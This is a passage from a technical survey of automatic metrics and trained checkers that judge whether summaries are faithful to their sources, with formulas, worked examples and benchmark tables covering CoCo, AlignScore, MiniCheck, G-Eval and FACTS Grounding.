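CoCo = (1/|K|) Σ [p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x) − p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x′)], with the sum over tokens in K

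A summariser is never trained on empty inputs, so the seemingly simpler option of leaving the source empty makes it give almost every token a probability near zero.

In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, a news report that Tiger Woods had practised at Augusta is summarised as "The American completed 11 holes of practice at Augusta on Monday". CoCo gives "Monday" a value of 0.63 and "Augusta" 0.41, but "American" only 0.03, because masking the source barely changes that word's probability. Woods is American, but that is not in the article, so the detail is true but unfaithful.

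Masking whole sentences worked best on the QAGS sets, with Pearson correlations of 0.588 on QAGS-CNN and 0.241 on QAGS-XSum. The best of the older metrics that Xie and colleagues tested reached 0.492 and 0.200. They did not include BARTScore, but She, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *CoP*, put the two side by side:

| Metric | QAGS-CNN (Pearson) | QAGS-XSum (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.714 | 0.227 |
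| CoCo | 0.588 | 0.241 |
| CoP | 0.730 | 0.266 |

CoCo is clearly worse than BARTScore on QAGS-CNN and only slightly better on QAGS-XSum. That small gain may have arisen because CoCo's scoring model for QAGS-XSum had been fine-tuned on XSum and BARTScore's had not.

The formula suggests why subtraction helps so little. Suppose "shut" has a probability of 0.10 with the full library story and 0.001 with the relevant sentence masked, while "keep" has 0.01 and 0.05. CoCo correctly ranks "shut" above "keep", with scores of 0.099 and −0.04. But the synonym "close", with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10, scores 0.70. The difference can never exceed the probability with the full source, so a true but unexpected word always scores low. CoCo also penalises very improbable words less severely than a logarithmic score would, which may explain part of its deficit on QAGS-CNN.

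She and her colleagues object that a masked document is unnatural text, so the language prior still affects the second probability. Their metric, CoP, keeps the source whole and adds the summary to the input for the second run. This should greatly raise the probability of unsupported words but only slightly raise that of supported words, which the source already made probable.

One test summary, about the hunt for a missing man, is faithful but clumsy: it contains the phrase "in the republic of Ireland" twice in a row. CoCo scores it lower than a fluent but false summary, while CoP scores it higher. CoP's advantage over BARTScore is larger on the two XSum test sets than on the two CNN/DailyMail sets, as expected if CoP reduces the effect of wording. Still, 0.266 is a weak correlation, and an accurate but unexpected word such as "shut" should also become much more probable when it appears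 in the input.

The ranking of these metrics is also uncertain. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) found no significant difference among BARTScore, CoCo and its own metric after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Copied, repeated and extracted text

Averaging over tokens creates another weakness, because a long stretch of predictable text can raise the score. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* found that whole CNN/DailyMail articles, submitted as their own summaries, averaged −0.368, far above the −1.376 of the human-written summaries. Adding up the log-probabilities without averaging reversed the order, with −166 for the articles and −83 for the human-written summaries, but a sum favours very short summaries. Adding 30 extra copies of a summary's last four words also raised its average score, to −1.091.

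Yuan and colleagues looked for bias by comparing BARTScore's ranking of 24 summarising systems with a human ranking. Ten of the systems were extractive, copying sentences from the article, and 14 were abstractive, writing new ones. BARTScore was less effective at telling good systems from bad among the extractive ones than among the abstractive ones. Yuan and colleagues expect this to matter less as abstractive systems become more common. The human ranking was based on how much of the reference summary's content each summary covered, so the finding does not show that BARTScore misjudges the faithfulness of extracted sentences.

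### Long source documents

BART can read at most 1,024 tokens. Longer sources usually have their ends cut off, so a true statement whose evidence comes late in the document looks unsupported. *LongDocFACTScore* (Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) uses scientific articles that average 3,209 tokens in the PubMed collection and 6,515 in arXiv.

Their method, also called LongDocFACTScore, finds the relevant passages first. For each summary sentence, it uses sentence embeddings to pick the three most similar source sentences and adds the sentence before and after each one. It then computes BARTScore for the summary sentence against each of these three snippets and keeps the highest score. The final score is the mean over the J sentences of the summary:

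LongDocFACTScore = (1/J) Σⱼ maxₖ BARTScore(sentence j | snippet k), with k = 1, 2, 3

The method took 8 seconds to score 15 summaries, compared with 1 second for BARTScore on truncated articles. Trying every source sentence increased the method's time to 134 seconds without improving its agreement with people.

Bishop and colleagues report these Kendall correlations with human judgements:

| Test set | Summaries | BARTScore | LongDocFACTScore |
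|---|---|---|---|
| LongSciVerify, PubMed | 45 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| LongSciVerify, arXiv | 45 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| LongEval, PubMed | 40 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The large gains come from LongSciVerify, which Bishop and colleagues built themselves. Its annotators judged each sentence against two snippets of the article rather than the whole article. The snippets were chosen by embedding similarity, much like the metric's own method of selecting evidence, so the test favours the metric. LongEval's annotators considered the full article, and the gain there was only 0.07.

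Scoring one snippet at a time also works poorly when a sentence draws on several parts of the source. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested BARTScore and five other metrics on long documents, using this kind of retrieval for most of the metrics. For legal judgments and science fiction stories, BARTScore fell sharply on broad sentences that resembled many parts of the source. These sentences had no human labels, so some of the low scores may have been accurate.

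They also had GPT-4o rewrite the summaries in seven ways meant to preserve their faithfulness, including paraphrase and simpler wording. Nearly every kind of rewriting lowered BARTScore on the legal summaries. The score barely changed on the fiction and science summaries, but it had little room to fall, since its average before rewriting was only about 0.03 when converted from logarithms to a scale from 0 to 1.

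## AlignScore and other checkers trained to detect support

BARTScore's model learns to write summaries, but its training never includes a claim labelled as unsupported. A checker learns from such labels.

The earliest checkers were classifiers borrowed from research on natural language inference (NLI). An NLI classifier compares a premise with a hypothesis and labels the pair entailment, contradiction or neutral. If the premise is "The council voted on Tuesday to close the Harbour Street library", the hypothesis "The council held a vote" is entailment, and "The council voted to keep the library" is contradiction. "The library opened in 1931" is neutral, because the premise doesn't say when the library opened. To test faithfulness, one uses the source document as the premise and a claim from the summary as the hypothesis, and counts the claim as supported only if the label is entailment.

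NLI classifiers have difficulty with length because most of their training examples pair one sentence with another, while a summary rests on a document of hundreds or thousands of words. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) reprints results from the original AlignScore study that show how much this matters. On the six datasets of the SummaC benchmark, a classifier trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, had an average ROC AUC of 47.9%, slightly worse than chance, while even ROUGE-2 reached 78.1%.

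### From sentence pairs to documents

FactCC (2019) used whole news articles as premises. Its training claims were sentences from those articles, some with errors introduced by rule, such as a swapped name or number or an added "not". A BERT model learned to tell which claims contained errors. FactCC averaged 68.8% on the SummaC benchmark. Its training was probably too easy, because the rules produced cruder errors than summarisers make and each claim came from a single sentence of the article.

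*SummaC* keeps the sentence-pair classifiers but splits the document and summary into sentences and scores each document sentence against each summary sentence. The library story has four sentences, so a three-sentence summary of it gives 12 entailment scores. The simpler version, SummaC-ZS, takes the best score for each summary sentence and averages these. SummaC-Conv uses a small trained layer to combine all the scores for each summary sentence. The two versions averaged 79.0% and 81.0%, about 30 points more than the MNLI classifier reading whole documents.

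The grid fails when a summary sentence combines facts from different sentences of the story. "The council voted to close a library that needs £2 million of repairs" follows from the story's first two sentences together, but neither one entails it alone.

The TRUE classifier, named after the benchmark it came with, takes a longer passage as its premise. It is a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 million examples from several entailment datasets. Its size and longer premise did not make up for training examples that do not resemble the task. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled claims written mostly by language models, and found a balanced accuracy of 61.0%, compared with 67.9% for SummaC-ZS, which has 60 million parameters.

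Question-answering metrics compare answers drawn from the summary and the source instead of testing entailment. QAGS generates questions from the summary, such as "When did the council vote?", and answers each one from both texts. QuestEval adds questions generated from the source, so it also penalizes omissions, which do not make a summary unfaithful. Both metrics use several models in sequence, and a badly worded question or a wrong answer can spoil the score of a faithful summary. QuestEval averaged 72.5% on the SummaC benchmark. QAFactEval, a later metric of this kind, reached 83.8%, but in the tests in *MiniCheck* it cost nine times as much to run as AlignScore and was about four points less accurate. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) also found that QuestEval's scores did not rise meaningfully after people corrected the factual errors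 in a set of summaries.

### How AlignScore works

AlignScore, published in 2023, widens both the premise and the training data. It is based on a relation called alignment. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, defines one text as aligned with a second if the second supports all the information in the first. For example, "I have been in the US" is aligned with "I have been in Kentucky, Kirby". "I have been in Europe" is not, because the original sentence contradicts it, and neither is "Kentucky has the best fried chicken", because it cannot be inferred from the original sentence.

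Many language tasks can be recast as questions about alignment, which gives the model far more training examples than NLI alone. AlignScore uses seven tasks:

| Task | First text | Second text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | Premise | Hypothesis | Aligned, contradictory or neutral |
| Fact verification | Evidence | Claim | Aligned, contradictory or neutral |
| Question answering | Passage | Question with a candidate answer | Aligned or not |
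| Information retrieval | Document | Search query | Aligned or not |
| Paraphrase detection | Sentence | Sentence | Aligned or not |
| Summarisation | Document | Summary | Aligned or not |
| Semantic similarity | Sentence | Sentence | A number from 0 to 1 |

The underlying model is RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with 355 million parameters in the larger version. Because the labels come in three forms, the model has three output layers, one for each form. Zha and colleagues train their follow-up model, ALIGN, on a weighted sum of the three errors:

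L = L₃₋way / log 3 + L_binary / log 2 + L_regression

The divisors put the two classification errors on the same scale. A model that spreads its probability evenly over k labels has an error of log k, so after the division its error is 1 whether there are two labels or three.

Some of the tasks supply only correct pairs, so the developers had to make incorrect ones. For question answering, they created incorrect answers by hiding the correct one in the passage and having another model guess it. They trained AlignScore on 4.7 million examples in total. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) reports that this took five days on eight GPUs.

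To score a summary, AlignScore cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the summary into sentences. It computes the probability of the "aligned" label for every chunk and sentence, keeps the best chunk for each sentence, and averages over the sentences. If f(cᵢ, sⱼ) is the probability that chunk i supports sentence j, and the summary has J sentences, then:

AlignScore = (1/J) Σⱼ maxᵢ f(cᵢ, sⱼ)

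Suppose a report of 1,000 tokens tells the library story at greater length. The first chunk describes the vote, the second the state of the building, and the third the arrangements for closing. With invented probabilities, a faithful summary of two sentences might give this grid:

| Summary sentence | Chunk 1: vote | Chunk 2: building | Chunk 3: closing | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the Harbour Street library. | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
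| Dana Price voted against closing a library that needs £2 million of repairs. | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

The score is (0.97 + 0.38) / 2 = 0.675. The second sentence is true but scores low because Price's vote is in one chunk and the repair bill in another, and taking the best chunk's score cannot combine their evidence. SummaC's grid has the same weakness, but here it affects only facts that are hundreds of words apart or on either side of a cut.

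Averaging sentence scores can hide a false claim. If nine sentences of a ten-sentence summary score 0.97 and the tenth reverses the vote and scores 0.02, the average is 0.875. That is well above the faithful summary's 0.675, although under the strict rule a single false claim makes the whole summary unfaithful. Harmless extra sentences can also raise an average, and Ramprasad and Wallace raised checkers' scores by adding sentences with no content. Using the lowest sentence score instead would fit the strict rule, but then one misjudged sentence would give a faithful summary a low score.

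These problems can be serious when a developer has to accept or reject a summary. Godbole and Jia tested AlignScore on a set of CNN/DailyMail summaries that average about three sentences and carry one label each. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 93% of the unsupported summaries. Averaging sentence scores is probably not the only cause, since every other checker and language model they tested accepted at least 59%.

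AlignScore ranked summaries better than earlier metrics on the SummaC benchmark, with an average ROC AUC of 88.6%, compared with 84.6% for UniEval, the best of them. The smaller version of AlignScore, with 125 million parameters, reached 87.4%. AlignScore did well on the TRUE benchmark partly because it had been trained on the training data of three of the 11 datasets. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 86.2% over all 11, but 82.0% without those three.

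### Better results from a tenth of the data

Wang and colleagues suspected that many of AlignScore's 4.7 million examples did more harm than good. They also noticed that tiny changes to a claim could make its score wrong. Given a passage about Napoleon's marriage to Marie Louise, a correct claim about her age scored 0.99, and it still scored 0.97 when her name was changed to "Mari Louze". Given a passage about mountains "about 2,000 ft" high, removing the comma from "2,000" in a matching claim lowered its score from 0.98 to 0.02.

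They cleaned the training data in several ways:

- They dropped four datasets that brought no improvement, including MS MARCO, a retrieval dataset. A document can be relevant to a search query without supporting any statement.
- They kept only examples whose source had fewer than 512 tokens, so that truncation could not remove the sentence that supports the claim.
- They joined each question to its answer as plain text. AlignScore's developers had used a model to turn the two into a statement, and many of its statements were poor.
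- They removed "wrong" answers that were really right. The model that guessed the hidden answers often produced the true one or something close to it, so AlignScore had learned to reject some supported claims.

Wang and colleagues took 20,000 examples from each remaining dataset, which left 452,000. They then added about 40,000 examples with altered names and numbers. Some of these changes alter the meaning ("100" to "101"), and others keep it ("100" to "one hundred"). They fine-tuned a DeBERTa model, a newer alternative to RoBERTa, that was already trained on NLI, and called the result LIM-RA, for "Less Is More – Robust AlignScore".

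LIM-RA beat AlignScore on all four of their benchmarks. The average ROC AUC rose from 82.9% to 87.6% on SummaC's datasets and from 68.5% to 73.2% on a new collection of text generated by language models. The study also trained intermediate versions, which help to separate the causes. These figures are averages over three of the benchmarks:

| Model | Training examples added | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
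| AlignScore (RoBERTa) | 4.7 million | 83.2% |
| RoBERTa, cleaned data | 452,000 | 84.1% |
| DeBERTa NLI model as downloaded | None | 82.1% |
| DeBERTa NLI model, cleaned data | 452,000 | 86.0% |
| LIM-RA | 490,000 | 86.4% |

Training RoBERTa on a cleaned tenth of the data gives a slightly better checker than training it on the full set, so the cleaning works, but it explains less than a third of the total gain. Much of the rest comes from the stronger starting model. An ordinary DeBERTa NLI classifier, with no alignment training, scores within about a point of AlignScore.

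Adding training examples with altered names and numbers raised the average scores only slightly, but it raised ROC AUC from 64.0% to 84.8% on test claims with changed names. Wang and colleagues made these test claims by the same method as the training examples, so the gain on natural misspellings may be smaller.

The study also shows how much AlignScore depends on formatting. Wang and colleagues ran it without the original clean-up rules, such as removing special tokens and capitalising the first letter of a text. On the five SummaC datasets that both studies used, it averaged 82.9%, compared with 87.8% in the original results. Skipping the clean-up could therefore reduce accuracy by more than most new checkers gain over earlier ones.

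### MiniCheck's synthetic training data

Neither version of AlignScore gets much practice with claims that combine several facts. *MiniCheck* describes a way to produce such practice with a large language model. One of its two methods starts from a claim written by a person, for example "The library closes in March and needs £2 million of repairs", and builds documents around it:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, which are statements too simple to divide further. Here these are the closing date and the repair bill.
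2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For the repair bill, they might be "Mending the library's roof will cost £1.5 million" and "The only other work needed, new wiring, will cost £500,000".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes the content of all these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences, say the one about wiring. If a check confirms that the repair bill no longer follows, this document does not support the claim.
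5. The program merges different subsets of the facts into shorter claims and pairs them with the documents. The document without the wiring sentence still supports "The library closes in March".

A claim with three facts yields seven such combinations. The same claim appears with documents that support it and documents that don't, and the two kinds differ by about one sentence. A model that relies only on shared words would do badly on these examples.

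The other method starts from real documents, because generated ones may not resemble those the checker will be used on. It divides a document into three chunks, has GPT-4 summarise each in a sentence, and deletes the chunk's sentences one at a time to see which facts in the summary are no longer supported. It also tests each summary sentence against the other two chunks, which may support the same facts in different words.

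Together the methods produced only 14,000 examples. For two of its three models, *MiniCheck* adds 21,000 from ANLI, a set of NLI examples that people wrote to fool existing classifiers. The results below are for the 13,000 test claims of LLM-AggreFact, with the total cost of checking them:

| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE classifier | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0% | $7.39 |
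| QAFactEval | 1.4 billion | – | 66.5% | $1.87 |
| SummaC-ZS | 60 million | 371,000 | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck (AlignScore, trained further) | 355 million | 14,000 more | 72.7% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 75.3% | $107 |

The cleanest comparison is between AlignScore and the model trained further from it, because the two have the same architecture and size. Training on 14,000 more examples, all synthetic, raised the score by 2.3 points over AlignScore, which was trained on 4.7 million. The Flan-T5 version scores within a point of GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost.

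A checker could also split each claim into atomic facts before judging it. *MiniCheck* tested this on GPT-4 and seven smaller checkers. Balanced accuracy changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points, while the cost rose two to four times. Rewriting claims so that they make sense alone, for instance by replacing "it" with "the library", improved none of the eight checkers, although it changed a third or more of the claims in most of the datasets concerned.

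Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (Bespoke-7B) is a larger checker in the same series, with 7 billion parameters. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it learned from 35,000 unpublished examples generated by the language model Llama-3.1-405B. On the validation part of LLM-AggreFact, Godbole and Jia measured an average balanced accuracy of 76.7% for Bespoke-7B, 72.8% for the Flan-T5 version and 70.5% for AlignScore. Bespoke-7B can also process much longer documents without splitting them, so it can be used to measure the effect of splitting.

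### What chunking costs

Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-7B twice on the same claims, first with the whole document and then with chunks of about 500 words, counting a claim as supported if any chunk supported it. Since the checker was the same both times, any difference comes from the chunking. The table gives results for four of the 12 datasets, using only documents longer than 500 words. The first figure in each cell is for the whole document and the second is for chunks.

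| Claims | True positive rate | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences and their cited sources | 84.4% → 63.3% | 86.5% → 90.6% | 85.5% → 76.9% |
| Summaries of meetings | 90.6% → 82.0% | 63.7% → 69.6% | 77.1% → 75.8% |
| Summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles | 92.3% → 83.0% | 24.4% → 37.8% | 58.4% → 60.4% |
| Answers to search questions | 86.0% → 84.8% | 85.7% → 85.7% | 85.9% → 85.3% |

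Chunking made Bespoke-7B stricter, even though every extra chunk is another chance for a false match. It accepted fewer supported claims on all 12 datasets and rejected more unsupported ones on all but one. On average, the share of claims it accepted fell by six percentage points. In most datasets, the loss on supported claims and the gain on unsupported ones nearly cancelled out, so a developer who looked only at balanced accuracy would miss the change. The exception was the Wikipedia set, where the checker accepted a quarter fewer supported claims with chunking.

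Godbole and Jia then looked for the claims that chunking should hurt most. For each claim, they computed the share of its word pairs that occur in the whole document and subtracted the highest share in any single chunk. A difference above zero suggests that the claim draws on more than one chunk, as the sentence about Dana Price and the repairs does. For these claims, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on 8 of 11 datasets, while the reverse change stayed below 5%. Verdicts changed less often when the difference was zero.

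AlignScore's chunks are shorter than the ones in this test, so the same problem probably affects it at least as much. Splitting the document this way penalizes summaries that combine information from distant parts of it, as a good summary of a long text must. Godbole and Jia advise checking against the whole document where possible, though some sources are too long for any checker to process at once.

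### A checker that explains its verdicts

The checkers described so far return only a number, so the reader has to find the error. FaithLens, which Si and colleagues released in December 2025, writes an explanation along with its verdict. It is a version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

FaithLens's training data came from 52,000 public examples, part of which Si and colleagues set aside for a second stage. For each of the others, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, wrote its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict. The researchers kept an example only if the verdict was right, the explanation raised the probability that the model in training gave to the correct label, and the example helped that model with a varied set of other cases. This filtering reduced the full set to 28,000. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and learns to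 favour those with the highest reward. FaithLens earned one point each for a correct verdict, the right format, and an explanation that led an untrained copy of Llama-3.1 to the correct verdict.

The study used HoVer, a dataset whose claims take several steps of reasoning to check, and a corrected version of LLM-AggreFact. It reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so its figures cannot be compared with the balanced accuracies above.

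| Checker | Parameters | Average over 12 datasets | HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 75.6 | 73.3 |
| FactCG | 435 million | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| ClearCheck | 8 billion | 80.1 | 80.3 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 7 billion | 80.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 86.1 | 82.9 |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | 86.4 | 82.9 |

FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2, a large OpenAI model from 2025, is too small to mean much, but checking 1,200 claims cost only $0.10 with FaithLens, compared with $15.30 with GPT-5.2. FaithLens still costs more than the smallest checkers because it writes out its reasoning before each verdict. At the price per claim reported in *MiniCheck*, the Flan-T5 version would check 1,200 claims for about two cents, though the two studies may have used different hardware.

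The training method accounts for most of the improvement. FactCG, a smaller checker, learned from the same public examples. When Si and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 directly on those examples, it scored 79.1, about a point more than FactCG. The explanations, filtering and reinforcement learning added the other seven points. Removing only the reward for useful explanations lowered the score by 0.7 points, so that reward mainly helps the reader. On 120 examples, people found FaithLens's explanations more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, but they more often preferred GPT-4o's for readability.

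### Checking text before it is finished

All these checkers are designed for complete sentences, but a language model writes one token at a time, so a checker can't detect an error in the third word until the sentence is finished. Earlier attempts to guide a model during writing had it provisionally complete the summary after each candidate token, then scored the result. This is slow, and it can penalise a good beginning for an error that appears only in the provisional ending.

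*PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) extends entailment to unfinished text. It counts a beginning as supported if some sensible continuation would make a text that the source entails. If the council voted on Tuesday according to the source, "The council voted on" passes because "Tuesday" may follow, but "The council voted on Friday" fails because no continuation can correct the day.

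This definition makes it easy to turn labelled summaries into training data. Once someone has marked the first unsupported phrase, every beginning that stops before the phrase is supported, and every beginning that includes all of it is unsupported. Harary and colleagues discarded beginnings that stop in the middle of the phrase, because the labels don't determine whether those are supported. They used the resulting data to train MiniTruePrefixes, a model with only 1 billion parameters.

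They measured F1 for detecting unsupported beginnings in two sets of summaries, one with errors that a language model had edited in and one with errors that had arisen naturally.

| Checker | Edited errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 72.9 | 33.3 |
| Same 1B model before training on beginnings | 69.8 | 27.5 |
| MiniTruePrefixes | 78.1 | 47.6 |

The advantage is greatest in roughly the first third of a sentence, where MiniTruePrefixes scored 27.0 and the version without the extra training scored 4.9. But an F1 of 47.6 on natural errors means the model still misses many errors or raises many false alarms.

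MiniTruePrefixes is accurate enough to improve a summariser. At each generation step, Harary and colleagues lower the probability of any candidate token that it classifies as unsupported. With this guidance, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote summaries as faithful as those of one with 8 billion, at the same speed and with half the memory.

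## G-Eval and other language models prompted as judges

An LLM judge needs only written instructions, whereas a checker learns to detect unsupported claims from thousands of labelled examples. The same LLM can rate faithfulness, fluency or any other quality that the instructions describe. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known design, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges.

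### From instructions to a score

G-Eval rates one quality at a time, in four steps:

1. A developer writes a task description and a criterion. The description tells the model that it will receive a news article's summary and must rate it. The criterion defines the quality and gives a scale, usually 1 to 5.
2. The model writes its own evaluation steps. The developer ends the prompt with the heading "Evaluation Steps:" and lets the model continue. For coherence, the steps were to find the article's main points, compare the summary with them and assign a rating.
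3. The developer adds the article, the summary and a form with a blank next to the name of the quality. The model fills in a rating.
4. A program averages all the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gives it.

The fourth step deals with two habits of language models. They often give most summaries the same rating, such as 3, and they answer in whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Both habits produce ties. If the possible ratings are s₁ to sₙ and p(sᵢ) is the probability of rating sᵢ, then:

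score = Σᵢ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Here are invented probabilities for two summaries of the library story, one of which gives the wrong day for the vote:

| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 4.10 |
| Wrong day | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 3.83 |

The paraphrase's score is 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.10. The most probable rating is 4 for both summaries, so they would tie without the weighting. But 3.83 is a high score for a summary that fails the strict rule.

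GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues estimated them. They had the model rate each summary 20 times, choosing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and counted how often each rating came up. Nine 4s out of 20 give p(4) = 0.45. With the probabilities in the table, 20 ratings are so small a sample that the estimated scores would put the two summaries in the wrong order roughly one time in six.

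### The original results

The table shows summary-level Spearman correlations for SummEval and Pearson correlations for QAGS. UniEval is a fine-tuned model that answers yes-or-no questions about a summary.

| Metric | SummEval, average | SummEval, consistency | QAGS-CNN | QAGS-XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.385 | 0.382 | 0.735 | 0.184 |
| UniEval | 0.474 | 0.446 | 0.682 | 0.461 |
| G-Eval (GPT-3.5) | 0.401 | 0.386 | 0.477 | 0.211 |
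| G-Eval (GPT-4) | 0.514 | 0.507 | 0.631 | 0.558 |

G-Eval became well known for its figure of 0.514, a record in 2023. That figure averages coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, while the other three columns cover faithfulness alone. On QAGS-CNN, where summaries copy heavily, G-Eval had a lower Pearson correlation than BARTScore and almost the same Spearman correlation (0.685 against 0.680). Its advantage was large on XSum, where a faithful summary often rewords the article.

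Liu, Iter and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. For consistency, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.507 to 0.501 without the probability weighting and to 0.493 without the evaluation steps. It fell to 0.421 when the prompt only asked for a rating from 1 to 5, with no task description, criterion or steps. Telling the model what to look for mattered much more than the weighting. The weighting seemed to do harm when measured by Kendall's τ, which was 0.459 without it and 0.425 with it. They attribute this to tied pairs, which are common with whole-number ratings and which τ counts neither for nor against the metric.

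### Preference for machine-written text

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Liu, Iter and colleagues tested this on news articles that each had one summary by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5. People had already compared the two summaries of each article. G-Eval with GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average score even for the articles where people preferred the freelance writer's summary. The differences were small, with every average between 3.75 and 4. The human preferences were also a weak standard, because agreement between annotators was only 0.07, barely above chance. GPT-4 was rating GPT-3.5's summaries, so the test did not measure whether a judge prefers its own output.

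*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) did measure that preference in eight models and found it especially strong in GPT-4. It suggests that the cause may be a preference for text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words a model can easily predict. Whether or not they had written such text themselves, the models rated it higher than people did. If so, self-preference is partly a preference for familiar wording, and an LLM judge shares some of BARTScore's weakness even though it does not score probability directly. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) cites a finding by Panickssery and colleagues that models better at recognising their own text also favour it more.

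A model that rates its own summaries highest may be biased, or its summaries may be the best. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that try to separate these explanations by adjusting for quality. Some still find a bias, and it can extend to other models from the same family, so using one of those as the judge instead may not remove the problem.

### FACTS Grounding and panels of judges

The usual remedy is a panel of judges from different developers. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark needs one because its judges are among the models it ranks. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. The requests ask for a summary, an answer or a rewritten text, and every response must rely on the document alone.

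In the first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every response. A judge passed a response only if every claim that needed support had it. A model's score was the share of its responses that passed, averaged over the three judges.

A response can pass this test by saying almost nothing. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter might answer only that the company "faced challenges". The same judges therefore decide separately whether each response meets the request, and a response that all three reject counts as inaccurate. This lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The judges were not good at this second task, with macro-F1 scores between 55 and 61 out of 100 on 450 human-labelled responses. Requiring a unanimous verdict makes it harder for one judge's mistake to disqualify a useful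 response, but it also catches fewer vague ones.

On average, the judges rated their own responses 3.23% higher than those of other models, but they differed much more in strictness. On the public half of the benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 86.7% of GPT-4o's responses, while GPT-4o passed only 71.7% of them. Because GPT-4o was harsher on its own responses than Gemini was, any preference for them can be detected only by comparing them with its ratings of other models' responses. Averaging across judges makes the ranking fairer, but the score still depends on which judges are used.

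A more recent pair of judges disagreed even more. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) had two models check the same 1,000 summaries. GPT-5.2 found hallucinations in none of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5%. When people examined a sample, they confirmed the shared verdict in 93% of the cases where the judges had agreed, but confirmed GPT-5.2's verdict in only 38% of the cases where they had disagreed. The study concludes that GPT-5.2 was too lenient, giving high ratings to summaries with minor errors.

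Panels can also improve accuracy if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. Real judges fall well short of this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested judges on rating text against written criteria. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. A panel of four beat its most accurate member by at most 2.3 points. These results show why three similar verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem, although the tests did not involve summaries.

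### One overall verdict or one for each claim

G-Eval gives a whole summary one rating. A judge can instead check each claim separately, as in *HalluScan* (2026), where the score is the share of claims that are supported. This shows where the errors are, but one false claim barely lowers the score of a long summary, as with AlignScore's average. FACTS Grounding instead fails a response if any claim in it is unsupported.

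Jacovi and colleagues compared both kinds of prompt on 402 human-labelled responses, of which about 13% were inaccurate. Under the "strict" prompt, the judge must label each sentence, quote the evidence and count a sentence as supported only if that evidence is indisputable. The "plain" prompt also requires labels and quotations but lacks the warning to be strict. The percentages below are calculated from the error rates they report.

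| Judge | Prompt | Accurate responses accepted | Inaccurate responses rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole response | 99% | 6% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | By sentence, plain | 88% | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | By sentence, strict | 83% | 68% | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Whole response | 96% | 5% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | By sentence, plain | 96% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | By sentence, strict | 95% | 44% | 69% |
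| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Whole response | 93% | 27% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | By sentence, plain | 69% | 53% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | By sentence, strict | 65% | 66% | 65% |

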